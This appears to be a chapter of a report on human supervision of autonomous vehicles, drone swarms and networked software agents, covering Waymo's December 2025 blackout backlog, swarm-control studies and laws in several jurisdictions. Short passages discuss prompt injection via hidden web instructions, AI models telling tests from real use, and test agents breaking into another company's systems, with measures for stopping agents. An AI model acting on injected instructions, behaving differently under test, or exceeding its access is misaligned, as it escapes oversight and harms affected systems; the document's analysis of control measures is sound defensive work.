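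If 829 cars each sent one extra request in the same minute, the added load averaged over a day would be only 35 requests an hour, or about 1 percent of the capacity calculated above. But even if all 70 agents were free, the last car would wait about 12 minutes for its answer.

Correlated requests can also lead to more requests, because a waiting car may block others that then need help getting round it. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted after a power cut in San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

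### The San Francisco power outage

That power cut began on Saturday, 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity. Many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask a remote agent to confirm that it can go. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars, and says that they worked in smaller outages. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog.

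Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed account in January. The city's side is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the fire, police and emergency departments. Together they give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark; Waymo's cars have little trouble with them |
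| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to let other crews in |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline about a car that is blocking an ambulance |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
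| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

Some cars added to the congestion by waiting at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo attributes the surge in requests to the scale of the blackout and its cars' caution. The junctions may also have been harder to judge after sunset, at about 4:55 p.m.

The average request rate would not have predicted this backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer and had been spread evenly between noon and 11 p.m., they would have produced about 640 requests an hour, less than a fifth of the 3,360 that 70 agents could handle under the earlier assumptions. (Waymo published its figure of 70 two months later, so the number on duty that evening may have been different.) The backlog therefore implies that requests were far more concentrated, took much longer to answer, or reached fewer agents than this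 calculation assumes.

### How many cars stopped

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point, and the fleet logged 1,593 stoppages there, so some cars must have stopped more than once. California's regulator counts a stoppage when a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakes stoppages for cars when it describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and SFCTA makes the same mistake. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the area.

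Waymo says that the car drove on by itself after over 96 percent of the stoppages, and that people had to retrieve it after the rest. It also cautions that not all the stoppages involved dark signals, because heavy traffic can hold up a car too. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes before driving on still causes a problem, so the length of the stoppages matters, but Waymo has not published it.

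SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, making one transit vehicle 41 minutes late. The blocked ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At a fire near Grant Avenue, another Waymo car blocked a second crew. The agency says its staff were too busy to record everything, so the true number was probably higher. It also acknowledges that it cannot easily separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the blackout.

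Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves, while the city documented at least four.

Waymo's phone line for emergency services also became overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. The phone line mattered because a dispatcher could identify which stationary car was delaying an ambulance, which the software could not do. The same event overloaded both the agents who helped the cars and the staff who could have told them which car to help first.

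Suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately. Waymo told a city hearing on 2 March that it had let trips in progress continue so passengers would reach their destinations. Cars returning to a depot might also have had to cross more dark junctions. A company that plans to withdraw its fleet in an emergency therefore has to start before its agents reach capacity.

### What Waymo changed

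Waymo has made three changes that address the cause of the backlog:

- Its cars now receive information about power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation.
- Staff can mark a whole region as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests about signals there.
- An internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

The second change is probably the most valuable, because one person's decision replaces hundreds of separate answers. Extra staff would help as much only if they arrived within minutes. But the change also removes a human check from many crossings, and a region marked by mistake would affect every car in it. Waymo has to show that its cars cross dark junctions safely without confirmation. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they do, but it is unclear how many a remote agent had confirmed.

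KQED reports that Waymo also told the hearing it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. When city supervisors asked whether agents in the Philippines had been part of the problem, Waymo's director of product management replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage. This is plausible, because the cars were waiting for an agent to become free, not for a slow connection.

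Bigger emergencies could be harder to handle. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could also damage the mobile network and prevent cars from sending requests. SFMTA asks for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and for joint exercises to test them. These requests are sensible because a company with several thousand cars cannot send someone out to each one, as a company with ten could. Waymo's fleet has since grown to 4,488 vehicles, which would be about 64 per agent if it still had 70 agents on duty.

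### Ratios set by rules

A regulator can directly limit how many vehicles one person supervises. Guidelines that China's transport ministry issued in December 2023 required at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. Human Progress attributes this ratio partly to safety and partly to worries about taxi drivers' jobs, and says China has since loosened it. The basic US rules for small drones are stricter and allow a remote pilot only one aircraft at a time without a waiver.

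At China's original ratio of one person for every three cars, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 people on duty, about 14 times as many as Waymo has. That many people would have prevented most of the backlog in San Francisco. If all three of a person's cars requested help at once and each answer took a minute, the last car would wait two minutes. But on an ordinary day, with about one request per car per hour, each person would have roughly three minutes of work an hour. A strict ratio could therefore leave supervisors with so little to do that they are not always alert.

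California instead regulates how long emergency workers wait to reach a human operator. A state law, AB 1777, required companies to have a phone line by 1 July 2026 that connects them within 30 seconds. Companies can still choose how many people to employ, and compliance is easy to check by calling the number. But the limit doesn't cover requests sent by the cars, and an operator who answers promptly may still be unable to move the car.

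### What a ratio has to state

A ratio such as 1:40 means little without the number of requests, their length, the peak load and the longest acceptable wait. Suppose a company has 3,000 cars running and 75 agents, and each car sends 1.5 requests an hour that take 40 seconds each. The agents are busy 67 percent of the time, just below the threshold that Cummings and Guerlain suggest, and almost no car has to wait.

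Then a blackout causes 500 extra requests in five minutes. Another 375 ordinary requests arrive in that time, and the agents can answer only about 560 of the 875. By the end, more than 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait nearly three minutes, even though the ratio is still 1:40. If the company has promised an answer within 30 seconds, it needs more agents, fewer requests or fewer cars on the road. Zoox told Senator Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will bring in more of them or make fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

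Finally, a company has to state what its cars do while they wait. Three hundred cars that have pulled over safely, as Aurora's trucks are meant to do, mainly inconvenience their passengers. But if they stop in junctions, a three-minute wait can hold up an ambulance, and even a much lower ratio of cars to supervisors might not be safe.

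## Supervising agents connected by a network

A remote worker who helps stopped cars one at a time can treat each car as a separate problem. This no longer works when a faulty update affects the whole fleet, or when drones block each other. The supervisor then has to understand and command a group, and stopping a group can be harder than stopping one machine.

The job depends on how the members of the group are connected:

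| | What the supervisor sees | What a command addresses | What "stop" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars that share software and a control centre | One car's request, or data from the whole fleet | A car, an area or a software version | A car pulls over, or the fleet stops doing something |
| Machines that coordinate with one another, such as drone swarms and warehouse robots | Positions and tasks on a map | A machine, a group or a task | Ground robots halt; drones hover, return or land without colliding |
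| Software agents on several computers | Logs, alerts and a list of running programs | A program, an account or a computer | The program ends everywhere and can no longer act |

A fleet supervisor can stop a behaviour without stopping any vehicles. When Waymo suspended freeway trips in November 2026, its cars kept driving on other roads. In a warehouse, a supervisor might halt every robot in one aisle so that a technician can enter, but robots elsewhere may then queue behind them.

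### One commander for a hundred robots

When robots work independently, the effort of commanding them grows in proportion to their number. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots at once. An operator can exceed this limit by giving one command to many robots, if they can work out the details themselves.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach with small drones and ground robots in mock towns on army bases. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied one team's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and could not see the real town. Pointing at a vehicle brought up its battery level, current task and whether its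 position data were up to date. Vehicles with the same task appeared as a group in one colour.

The commander could send a command to a particular vehicle or to every vehicle with a certain label, or could name only a task, such as surveying a building, and let software called the dispatcher choose suitable vehicles nearby. Choosing the vehicles by hand gave more control but took longer. The commander could also tell one vehicle to stop or return, or end a whole task by selecting it from a list.

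Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots. An algorithm used data from wearable sensors to estimate the commanders' workload, and 3.2 percent of its 12,181 estimates were in the overload range. At one estimate every five seconds, that is about 32 minutes of overload in 17 hours. This is encouraging, but only two commanders took part, and both had helped to develop the system. Other people changed the drones' batteries, and missions often included simulated vehicles alongside real ones. The exercise therefore provides little evidence of how a newly trained employee would cope.

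The interface can also make a large difference. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people tried to herd 25 simulated agents into a pen. They penned an average of 20 with an interface based on shepherding and 10 by teleoperation.

A supervisor's workload depends on recent changes in the number of machines as well as on the number itself. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewers had to report its colour and rate their workload. After the swarm shrank slightly, people tended to find the work harder than if it had been that size all along. When it grew by eight drones at once, they made more mistakes. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that in practice software could often report a missing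 drone, so the study measures how well people follow a group more than how well they supervise one. But it suggests that a supervisor who suddenly takes over a colleague's drones may need time to adjust.

### Congestion that nobody ordered

A swarm can do things that nobody commanded, because each machine responds to the others around it. Brown and Adams examined a shift at Fort Campbell where the team deployed 74 vehicles, in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). The opening plan sent out as many drones as possible to survey buildings. Each survey needed four drones for the walls and one for the roof, and every drone planned its own route. A drone that couldn't find a clear route had to hover while it tried again, which drained a battery that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

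In the first hour, the logs recorded 241 blockages of a minute or less and very few longer ones. The commander nudged vehicles and cancelled tasks by hand to clear the congestion. An alarm that reports only faulty machines would miss these blockages, because a drone can be stuck even when it is working properly.

The number of blockages can also mislead a supervisor, and total time blocked is a better warning sign. In simulations before the exercise, drones that started two metres apart had the fewest blockages but spent the most time blocked. As congestion got worse, drones were stuck for longer instead of getting stuck more often. The simulations also suggested that wider spacing at launch reduces congestion, up to a point, and that launching the drones in three waves leads to less total time blocked than launching them in one or six.

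### When a command comes too early

In some robot swarms, a supervisor who immediately corrects a drift off course makes matters worse, because the robots are still responding to the previous command. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence".

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people directed 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square to find hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it together. Each robot misjudged each commanded heading by a random amount, then every two seconds adopted the average of its own heading and those of its neighbours. For example, three robots sent east, at 90 degrees, might set off at 60, 85 and 125 degrees, then settle on 90 if each can sense the other two. A new command introduces new errors, so frequent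 commands can scatter the group before it settles.

Each person did the task with and without a ten-second delay in each direction:

| | Heading commands | Targets found |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 16.7 |
| Delay, with a display predicting the robots' positions | 18.9 | 18.9 |

The swarm stayed better connected with the delay, apparently because people waited to see the effect of each command before giving another. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence, but the support is indirect because the better-connected swarm still found fewer targets.

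*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) provides stronger evidence by proving mathematically that the effect exists for a class of linear systems. It also gives an algorithm for calculating the best moment to send a command. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports that people can learn to come close to this moment by themselves. Displays that show the robots' progress towards agreement can help them.

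All this work is about steering a swarm towards a goal. If a drone is heading for a crowd, waiting for the swarm to settle uses up the time budget. A stop command therefore has to work whatever state the swarm is in.

### How much influence to give the supervisor

Supervisors can also harm a swarm by having too much influence over it. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019), in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, simulated 100 robots that chose a site the way honeybees choose a nest. The robots explored, reported to a hub and recruited others until enough of them agreed. Without human help, the swarm chose the best site in 34 percent of runs. When 36 volunteers guided it by placing beacons on a map, it did so in 50 to 69 percent of trials, depending on how much influence the volunteers had.

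The best amount of influence seemed to depend on how accurate the volunteers' information was. With an accurate map, volunteers who could place one beacon at a time succeeded in 11 of 12 trials, and those who could place eight succeeded in 6 of 12. When the map showed the wrong quality for most sites, those with one beacon succeeded in 7 of 12 trials and those with eight in 11 of 12. Volunteers with eight could use the extra beacons to check the map. The groups were too small for either difference to be statistically significant by itself, but the overall interaction between influence and information is significant.

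Too much input could also prevent a decision. The swarm failed to settle on a site in 7 of 36 trials with eight beacons, compared with 1 of 36 with one beacon. In a separate simulation, an operator who didn't know about hazards near the best site lured robots towards that site. The swarm lost at most 21 percent of its robots when the beacons were weak and at least 80 percent when they were strong.

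Ashcraft and colleagues also tried software that limited how many robots would respond to a beacon. It worked well with simulated operators, but the human volunteers did worse with it than with either of the other arrangements. A company that tests its safeguards only on simulated supervisors could wrongly conclude that they will help real ones.

The type of command also matters. In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues compared two types, selecting robots and placing beacons. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), summarising such studies, reports that swarms searching simple environments did best with no human influence, while selection worked best in complex ones. As swarms grew, beacons became more attractive because they required less from the operator.

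### Faults that reach the whole fleet

A human driver who misunderstands a road sign makes that mistake alone. Only a small number of Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, but the company recalled its whole driverless fleet because any car with the same software could do the same. (Shared software also means that one good fix can reach every car.)

Companies can limit the damage from faulty updates by sending each update to a few vehicles first, but this works better for common faults than for rare ones. Suppose an update causes a dangerous error once every million miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would make about four such errors a week. A trial on 1 percent of the fleet would cover 40,000 miles a week, so the error would take 25 weeks, on average, to appear. An error that occurred every 10,000 miles would appear about four times in the first week of the trial.

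Withdrawing a bad update may not repair the machines that already have it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the computers by hand. The update did not involve AI, but one that disabled a fleet of cars would create the same problem on the road. Each car therefore needs to be able to stop safely and return to its previous software without help from the network.

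A stop command may also reach only part of a group. At Fort Campbell, vehicles needed a line of sight to a mobile-network base station, so they sometimes lost contact. If a commander orders 74 vehicles to stop while 4 are out of contact, those 4 carry on until they reconnect or their lost-link response begins, and the stopped vehicles may be in their way. The display should therefore show which vehicles have confirmed the order.

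### Intruders

A connection that lets a company update every car may also let an intruder reach them. In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used the mobile phone network to take control of a moving Jeep Cherokee, driven by a journalist who had agreed to the test. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Each vehicle needed a software update, but the network operator could block the researchers' route to all of them at once. A company therefore needs defences in the network as well as in each vehicle.

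AI agents give attackers another route, because a language model may follow malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page that it reads. If a hundred agents read the same page, one attacker might influence all of them without breaking into any computer.

Researchers who apply language models to transport have paid little attention to security. Conti, Perinello and Salviati (2026), in *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility*, reviewed 35 papers and found only two that implemented even partial security measures. Most of the 35 were about tasks such as predicting or managing traffic. The papers describe research systems, so this finding doesn't show that commercial products are equally exposed.

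### In what sense a software agent moves

A software agent that works across several computers creates some of the same difficulties as a moving machine. Suppose a company uses one to transfer customer records from old servers to new ones. The agent's surroundings change because each server has its own files, software and permissions. An agent that did well on a test server may misinterpret a folder on a live one, much as a car may fail outside its operating domain. Testing may also fail to detect dangerous capabilities before release because AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

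The agent's location is also unclear. The language model may run in an AI company's data centre, while the program that calls it runs on a rented cloud server and changes a database somewhere else. Each place can have a different owner with a different way to intervene. The AI company can refuse further requests, the cloud provider can shut down the server, and the database's owner can withdraw access.

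*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when several companies develop, adapt and use one AI system, none of them fully understands how it works. A drone can also involve several companies, but people on the ground can at least see where it is.

The comparison with physical movement also fails because a program, unlike a drone, can run in many places at once. Stopping one copy leaves the others running. A copy can also appear on another continent within seconds, without passing anyone who might notice it.

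A software agent is often easier to stop than a drone because it cannot fall when paused. Pausing it is not always safe, though. Interrupting a transfer of customer records may leave half of them on the old server and half on the new one, and pausing an agent that controls a furnace could be as dangerous as cutting a drone's motors.

Speed still matters for networked agents, but it is measured in actions per second instead of metres per second. An agent that takes two actions a second completes 120 in the minute a supervisor spends reading an alert.

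### Stopping an agent on several computers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. To stop agents that act on several computers, a supervisor usually needs more than one of these measures:

| Measure | What it does | What it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Withdraws the passwords or digital keys that let the agent use a service | The program is still running and may have other access |
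| Isolate a host | Cuts a computer off from the network | The program can still act on that computer, and copies may run elsewhere |
| Limit where agents run | Keeps them to approved computers | Harmful actions on those computers |
| Keep an inventory | Shows the supervisor what there is to stop | Agents that nobody recorded |

If the agent in the earlier example starts deleting customer records, revoking its database access is the fastest way to protect the remaining records. Isolating its server also prevents the agent from reaching other systems, but interrupts any legitimate work on that server. The supervisor can then end the agent's program and check whether it had started any others.

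That check may be difficult because, as Reed and colleagues point out, an agent can recruit other AIs as assistants, including untrustworthy ones. If another company runs an assistant under its own account, revoking the first agent's credentials may not affect the assistant. The inventory should therefore record who started each agent, where it runs, which credentials it has and which other agents it has started. If a company's inventory lists 95 percent of its 200 agents, an order to stop every agent on the list leaves 10 running.

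A company can rely less on a complete inventory of its agents by giving each one permission that expires unless the company renews it. A forgotten agent then eventually loses its access.

The length of the permission is a compromise. If it lasts five minutes, an agent that takes two actions a second could take up to 600 more actions after the supervisor decides not to renew it. A ten-second permission would cut the maximum to 20, but a short fault in the renewal service could then halt every agent at once.

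## Legal requirements for cars and mobile machines

Companies have so far made most of the choices about supervision, such as what remote staff may do and how many cars each person covers, but lawmakers have started to make some of them. The table shows the legal position on 1 December 2026.

| Rule | Supervisor | Time limit | Qualifications | Who answers for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, driverless vehicles (since July 2021) | A Technical Supervisor, who need not watch all the time | "Without undue delay" | Technical training and a driving licence | The vehicle's keeper, its maker and the supervisor, each for their own duties |
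| UK, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (not yet fully in force) | A user-in-charge on board, or a licensed operator | Set when a vehicle is authorised | A driving licence for the user-in-charge | The authorised company and the operator |
| UN Regulation 185 (late January 2027 at the earliest) | A fallback user for some systems, nobody on board for others | The car must check that the user is ready | Left to national law | The manufacturer |
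| California, driverless cars (since July 2026, with more from July 2028) | A remote operator who answers emergency officials | 30 seconds for calls, two minutes for closed areas | From 2028, a valid licence for remote drivers | The company that holds the permit |
| EU Machinery Regulation (from January 2027) | A supervisor, "where relevant" | None | None | The manufacturer |

### Germany's Technical Supervisor

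Germany allows driverless vehicles on public roads if the authorities have approved the vehicle and the area where it runs. The explanatory memorandum to the law allowing this gives shuttle buses and goods transport as examples (Library of Congress, 2021). The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), the national road traffic act, replaces the driver with a Technical Supervisor, who must be a natural person able to deactivate the self-driving function and approve manoeuvres.

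Suppose a fallen tree blocks a shuttle's lane and the only way round is across a solid line. The shuttle may not break a traffic rule by itself, so it has to stop in the safest place it can reach and switch on its hazard lights. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and nobody would be in danger. The supervisor can also specify a different manoeuvre, but the shuttle has to check it and refuse if it would endanger anyone.

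The supervisor is therefore in the loop when the shuttle needs to break a rule, and on the loop the rest of the time. The supervisor and the passengers can deactivate the system at any moment, and the shuttle must then stop safely. This is a stronger veto than any Waymo described to Senator Markey.

However, German law does not require the supervisor to look for reasons to use this veto. *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, an overview by the law firm CMS, says that the supervisor must monitor the vehicle, but the act is less demanding because the vehicle must be able to drive without permanent monitoring. Most of the supervisor's duties begin with a signal from the vehicle, such as a proposed manoeuvre, a warning about its condition or a request to deactivate it. When the vehicle makes an emergency stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers without undue delay, but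 the act sets no specific time limit.

Because the supervisor mostly waits for signals, the act requires the vehicle to detect when it has reached its limits and stop safely. The vehicle must also stop if the radio link fails or an intruder gets into it. The Cruise and Waymo cases show that the legal duty to detect those limits is hard to meet.

An accompanying ordinance requires the supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as a driving licence. This is much stricter than the road-rule training Waymo gives its agents abroad, but a mechanical engineering degree may not help a supervisor recognise the signals on a school bus. The manufacturer must also offer training in the supervisor's tasks, which is probably more useful.

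The act also requires the vehicle's keeper (usually the company that runs it) to keep records when a supervisor intervenes. These must include the approved manoeuvres, the commands sent to the vehicle and data on the connection, such as latency. The federal motor transport authority can demand these records when it needs them to monitor safety. A German regulator could therefore work out how often people help a fleet, a figure the companies refused to give the senator.

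Germany's 2021 rules did not cover remote driving (Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, *German Framework for Autonomous Driving*, 2024). Germany later drafted a separate ordinance for a five-year trial and notified the European Commission of it (2024). The trial began in December 2025. Unlike a Technical Supervisor, someone who steers a car remotely is legally its driver.

### The UK's user-in-charge and licensed operator

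The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must set safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Some of these vehicles will still need a person on board who can take over, whom the act calls the user-in-charge. While the system is driving, the user-in-charge generally commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light, but they remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance. If the car issues a takeover request, it must give them enough time to respond and must keep driving safely until that time runs out. After that, they have a driver's normal responsibilities again, even if they have not taken control.

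Other vehicles will make journeys with no user-in-charge. On these journeys, a licensed operator will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. This goes further than the German supervisor's duties, but how much further will depend on the licensing rules.

A separate company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The government can fine the company or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. Hiding safety information from the government is a crime, and prosecutors can charge senior managers as well as the company.

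Much of the act depends on detailed regulations. In 2025, the government planned to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

### The UN regulation that is not yet in force

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Their technical content is largely the same. Countries have to write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law, while UN Regulation No. 185 lets a manufacturer get approval in one participating country and have others recognise it.

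Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will enter into force around the end of January 2027. Reports that the UN "adopted" it in June refer to the vote.

The rules separate systems that need a fallback user from systems that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a system that needs a fallback user must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. The older Regulation 157 sets a minimum handover time of ten seconds for motorway systems. A readiness check is better suited to drivers who respond slowly, if the car can tell a ready driver from one who is only facing forward.

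Manufacturers will have to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough. They will also need a safety management system for finding and fixing problems. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, the rules rely on these, and on monitoring cars in use, more than on pass-fail tests. This makes sense because no test track can reproduce every closed lane. But a safety case is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong, and one of them may be that a remote worker will give the right answer.

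The draft is vague about those workers. It refers to remote activities 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to a proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The proposal calls for separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. Without them, two manufacturers could use the same words, one for a person who watches a car continuously and the other for a person who answers its questions.

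The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, describes the rules as the start of a regulatory framework that will evolve, not a definitive validation of the technology. That seems fair, because the rules leave open what remote staff should do.

### Blocked ambulances and who should move the car

The United States has no general federal rule on how companies must supervise driverless cars. States decide who may operate them, and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, can require recalls.

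On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless systems that it had found "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that NHTSA's letter mentions cars driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. NHTSA told the developers to prioritise fixing this and said it would keep using its enforcement powers.

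The letter did not create a new rule. Later that month, NHTSA began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists interactions with emergency responders among the possible topics. The comment period runs until July 2027. A bill in Congress, H.R. 10033, would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and a binding NHTSA rule within two years, but according to Legal 500, Congress is unlikely to act on it this session.

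California has moved faster. Its April 2026 rules took effect on 1 July and require companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Every driverless car must have a two-way voice device so that an official beside it can speak to an operator. Officials can also send an electronic message marking an area as closed, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area.

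Two minutes is quick for a company, but a car at 25 mph travels 1.3 km in that time, so one that is a few streets from a fire can get there before the order reaches the car. The order also doesn't help a car that is already stuck between two fire engines.

In the San Francisco blackout, emergency workers had to move driverless cars that had stopped, which took them away from their own work. Companies can fairly reply that an officer beside the car can often move it sooner than an employee from across town. Human drivers also block ambulances, but they can usually move when a firefighter shouts at them, so a company that removes the driver should provide a substitute that works about as quickly.

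Senate Bill 1246, which California's governor signed on 30 September 2026, gives companies more of this work. Most of the bill takes effect on 1 July 2028. Companies will have to send a "local incident technician" immediately when a car blocks traffic or an emergency official asks for help, and the technician must be able to drive or tow the car away. The state will also offer police voluntary training on driverless cars and certify the training that manufacturers provide on manual override. This combination is sensible because an officer can deal at once with a car that is delaying an ambulance and leave less urgent cases to the technician.

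The penalties are weaker, since a city or county can seek up to $10,000 per vehicle only if a car blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. A patient in cardiac arrest may die within a few minutes, so a car could contribute to a death without reaching that threshold. The fine is more likely to deter companies from leaving cars stranded for hours than to prevent short, dangerous delays.

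Two other parts of SB 1246 address problems seen in the blackout and in the senator's inquiry. Companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may need at once. That should help, although they also need enough staff to answer the calls. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. As Legal 500 describes it, this rule applies to people who drive, so it may not affect Waymo's advisers in the Philippines.

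California will publish quarterly statistics for each company, based on records of technicians' response times, obstructions and crashes. Legal 500 does not list wrong answers from remote staff among these records. The state's most powerful tool is still the permit, which it used in November 2026 to keep Waymo off freeways.

### Machines that need a supervisor because they move

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers products such as warehouse robots and driverless forklifts. It is the clearest example of a law that imposes extra requirements on machines because they move. All machinery must meet general safety requirements, and a further chapter of the consolidated text (European Union, 2026) applies to machines "presenting risks due to their mobility".

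The old directive did not really account for autonomous machines because it assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement, according to an EU document published by the Austrian Parliament. The regulation that replaces it defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can carry out its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. It also defines a supervisor as the person responsible for overseeing that machinery.

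Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function, meaning a device through which the supervisor receives information and gives limited orders from a distance. These are the main requirements:

- The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- The information must give a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and where.
- The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention.
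- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

The earlier example of a warehouse robot with an arm shows the difference. Bolted to the floor, the robot has to meet the general requirements. On wheels and driving itself, it may also need a supervisory function. It must work in an enclosed zone, have sensors that detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. Its instructions have to describe where it is meant to travel. (The chapter also covers some machines that stand still while working but have equipment that makes them easier to move, so wheels alone can bring a machine within its scope.)

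Limiting a supervisor to stopping, starting or parking a forklift is a good safeguard because neither the supervisor nor an intruder using the supervisor's account can then steer it into a colleague. The control system must also keep performing its safety functions when it receives a remote order, so the forklift should not start while someone is standing in front of the forks.

One requirement, if applied literally, could prevent a supervisor from stopping the machine. The machine may accept the supervisor's orders, including an order to stop, only when the supervisor can see its working area, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are working. If the camera failed, the machine would have to ignore a stop command when the supervisor had most reason to send one. A better design would treat the loss of the picture as a loss of the supervisory function and stop the machine automatically.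 This also fits the rule that the machine can't operate without that function.

The regulation is less clear about what the supervisor must do. It describes supervision as "non permanent", so nobody has to watch the screen all the time. The device must be active, but it can be active when nobody is there to hear its alarm. The chapter does not limit how many machines one supervisor may cover or set a maximum response time. These are mostly matters for the employer, whereas the regulation mainly addresses the manufacturer.

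### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override it and stop it. Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate.

But Article 14 does not apply directly to road vehicles. The act divides existing product laws into two sections. AI in products covered by Section A has to meet the act's high-risk requirements. For products covered by Section B, which has included cars from the start, the act mostly obliges the European Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes future rules. A carmaker therefore can't breach Article 14 by selling a car that is hard to supervise, though it could breach a later vehicle rule based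 on that article.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. As adopted, it allowed for a "remote intervention operator" outside the vehicle but did not let that person drive it.

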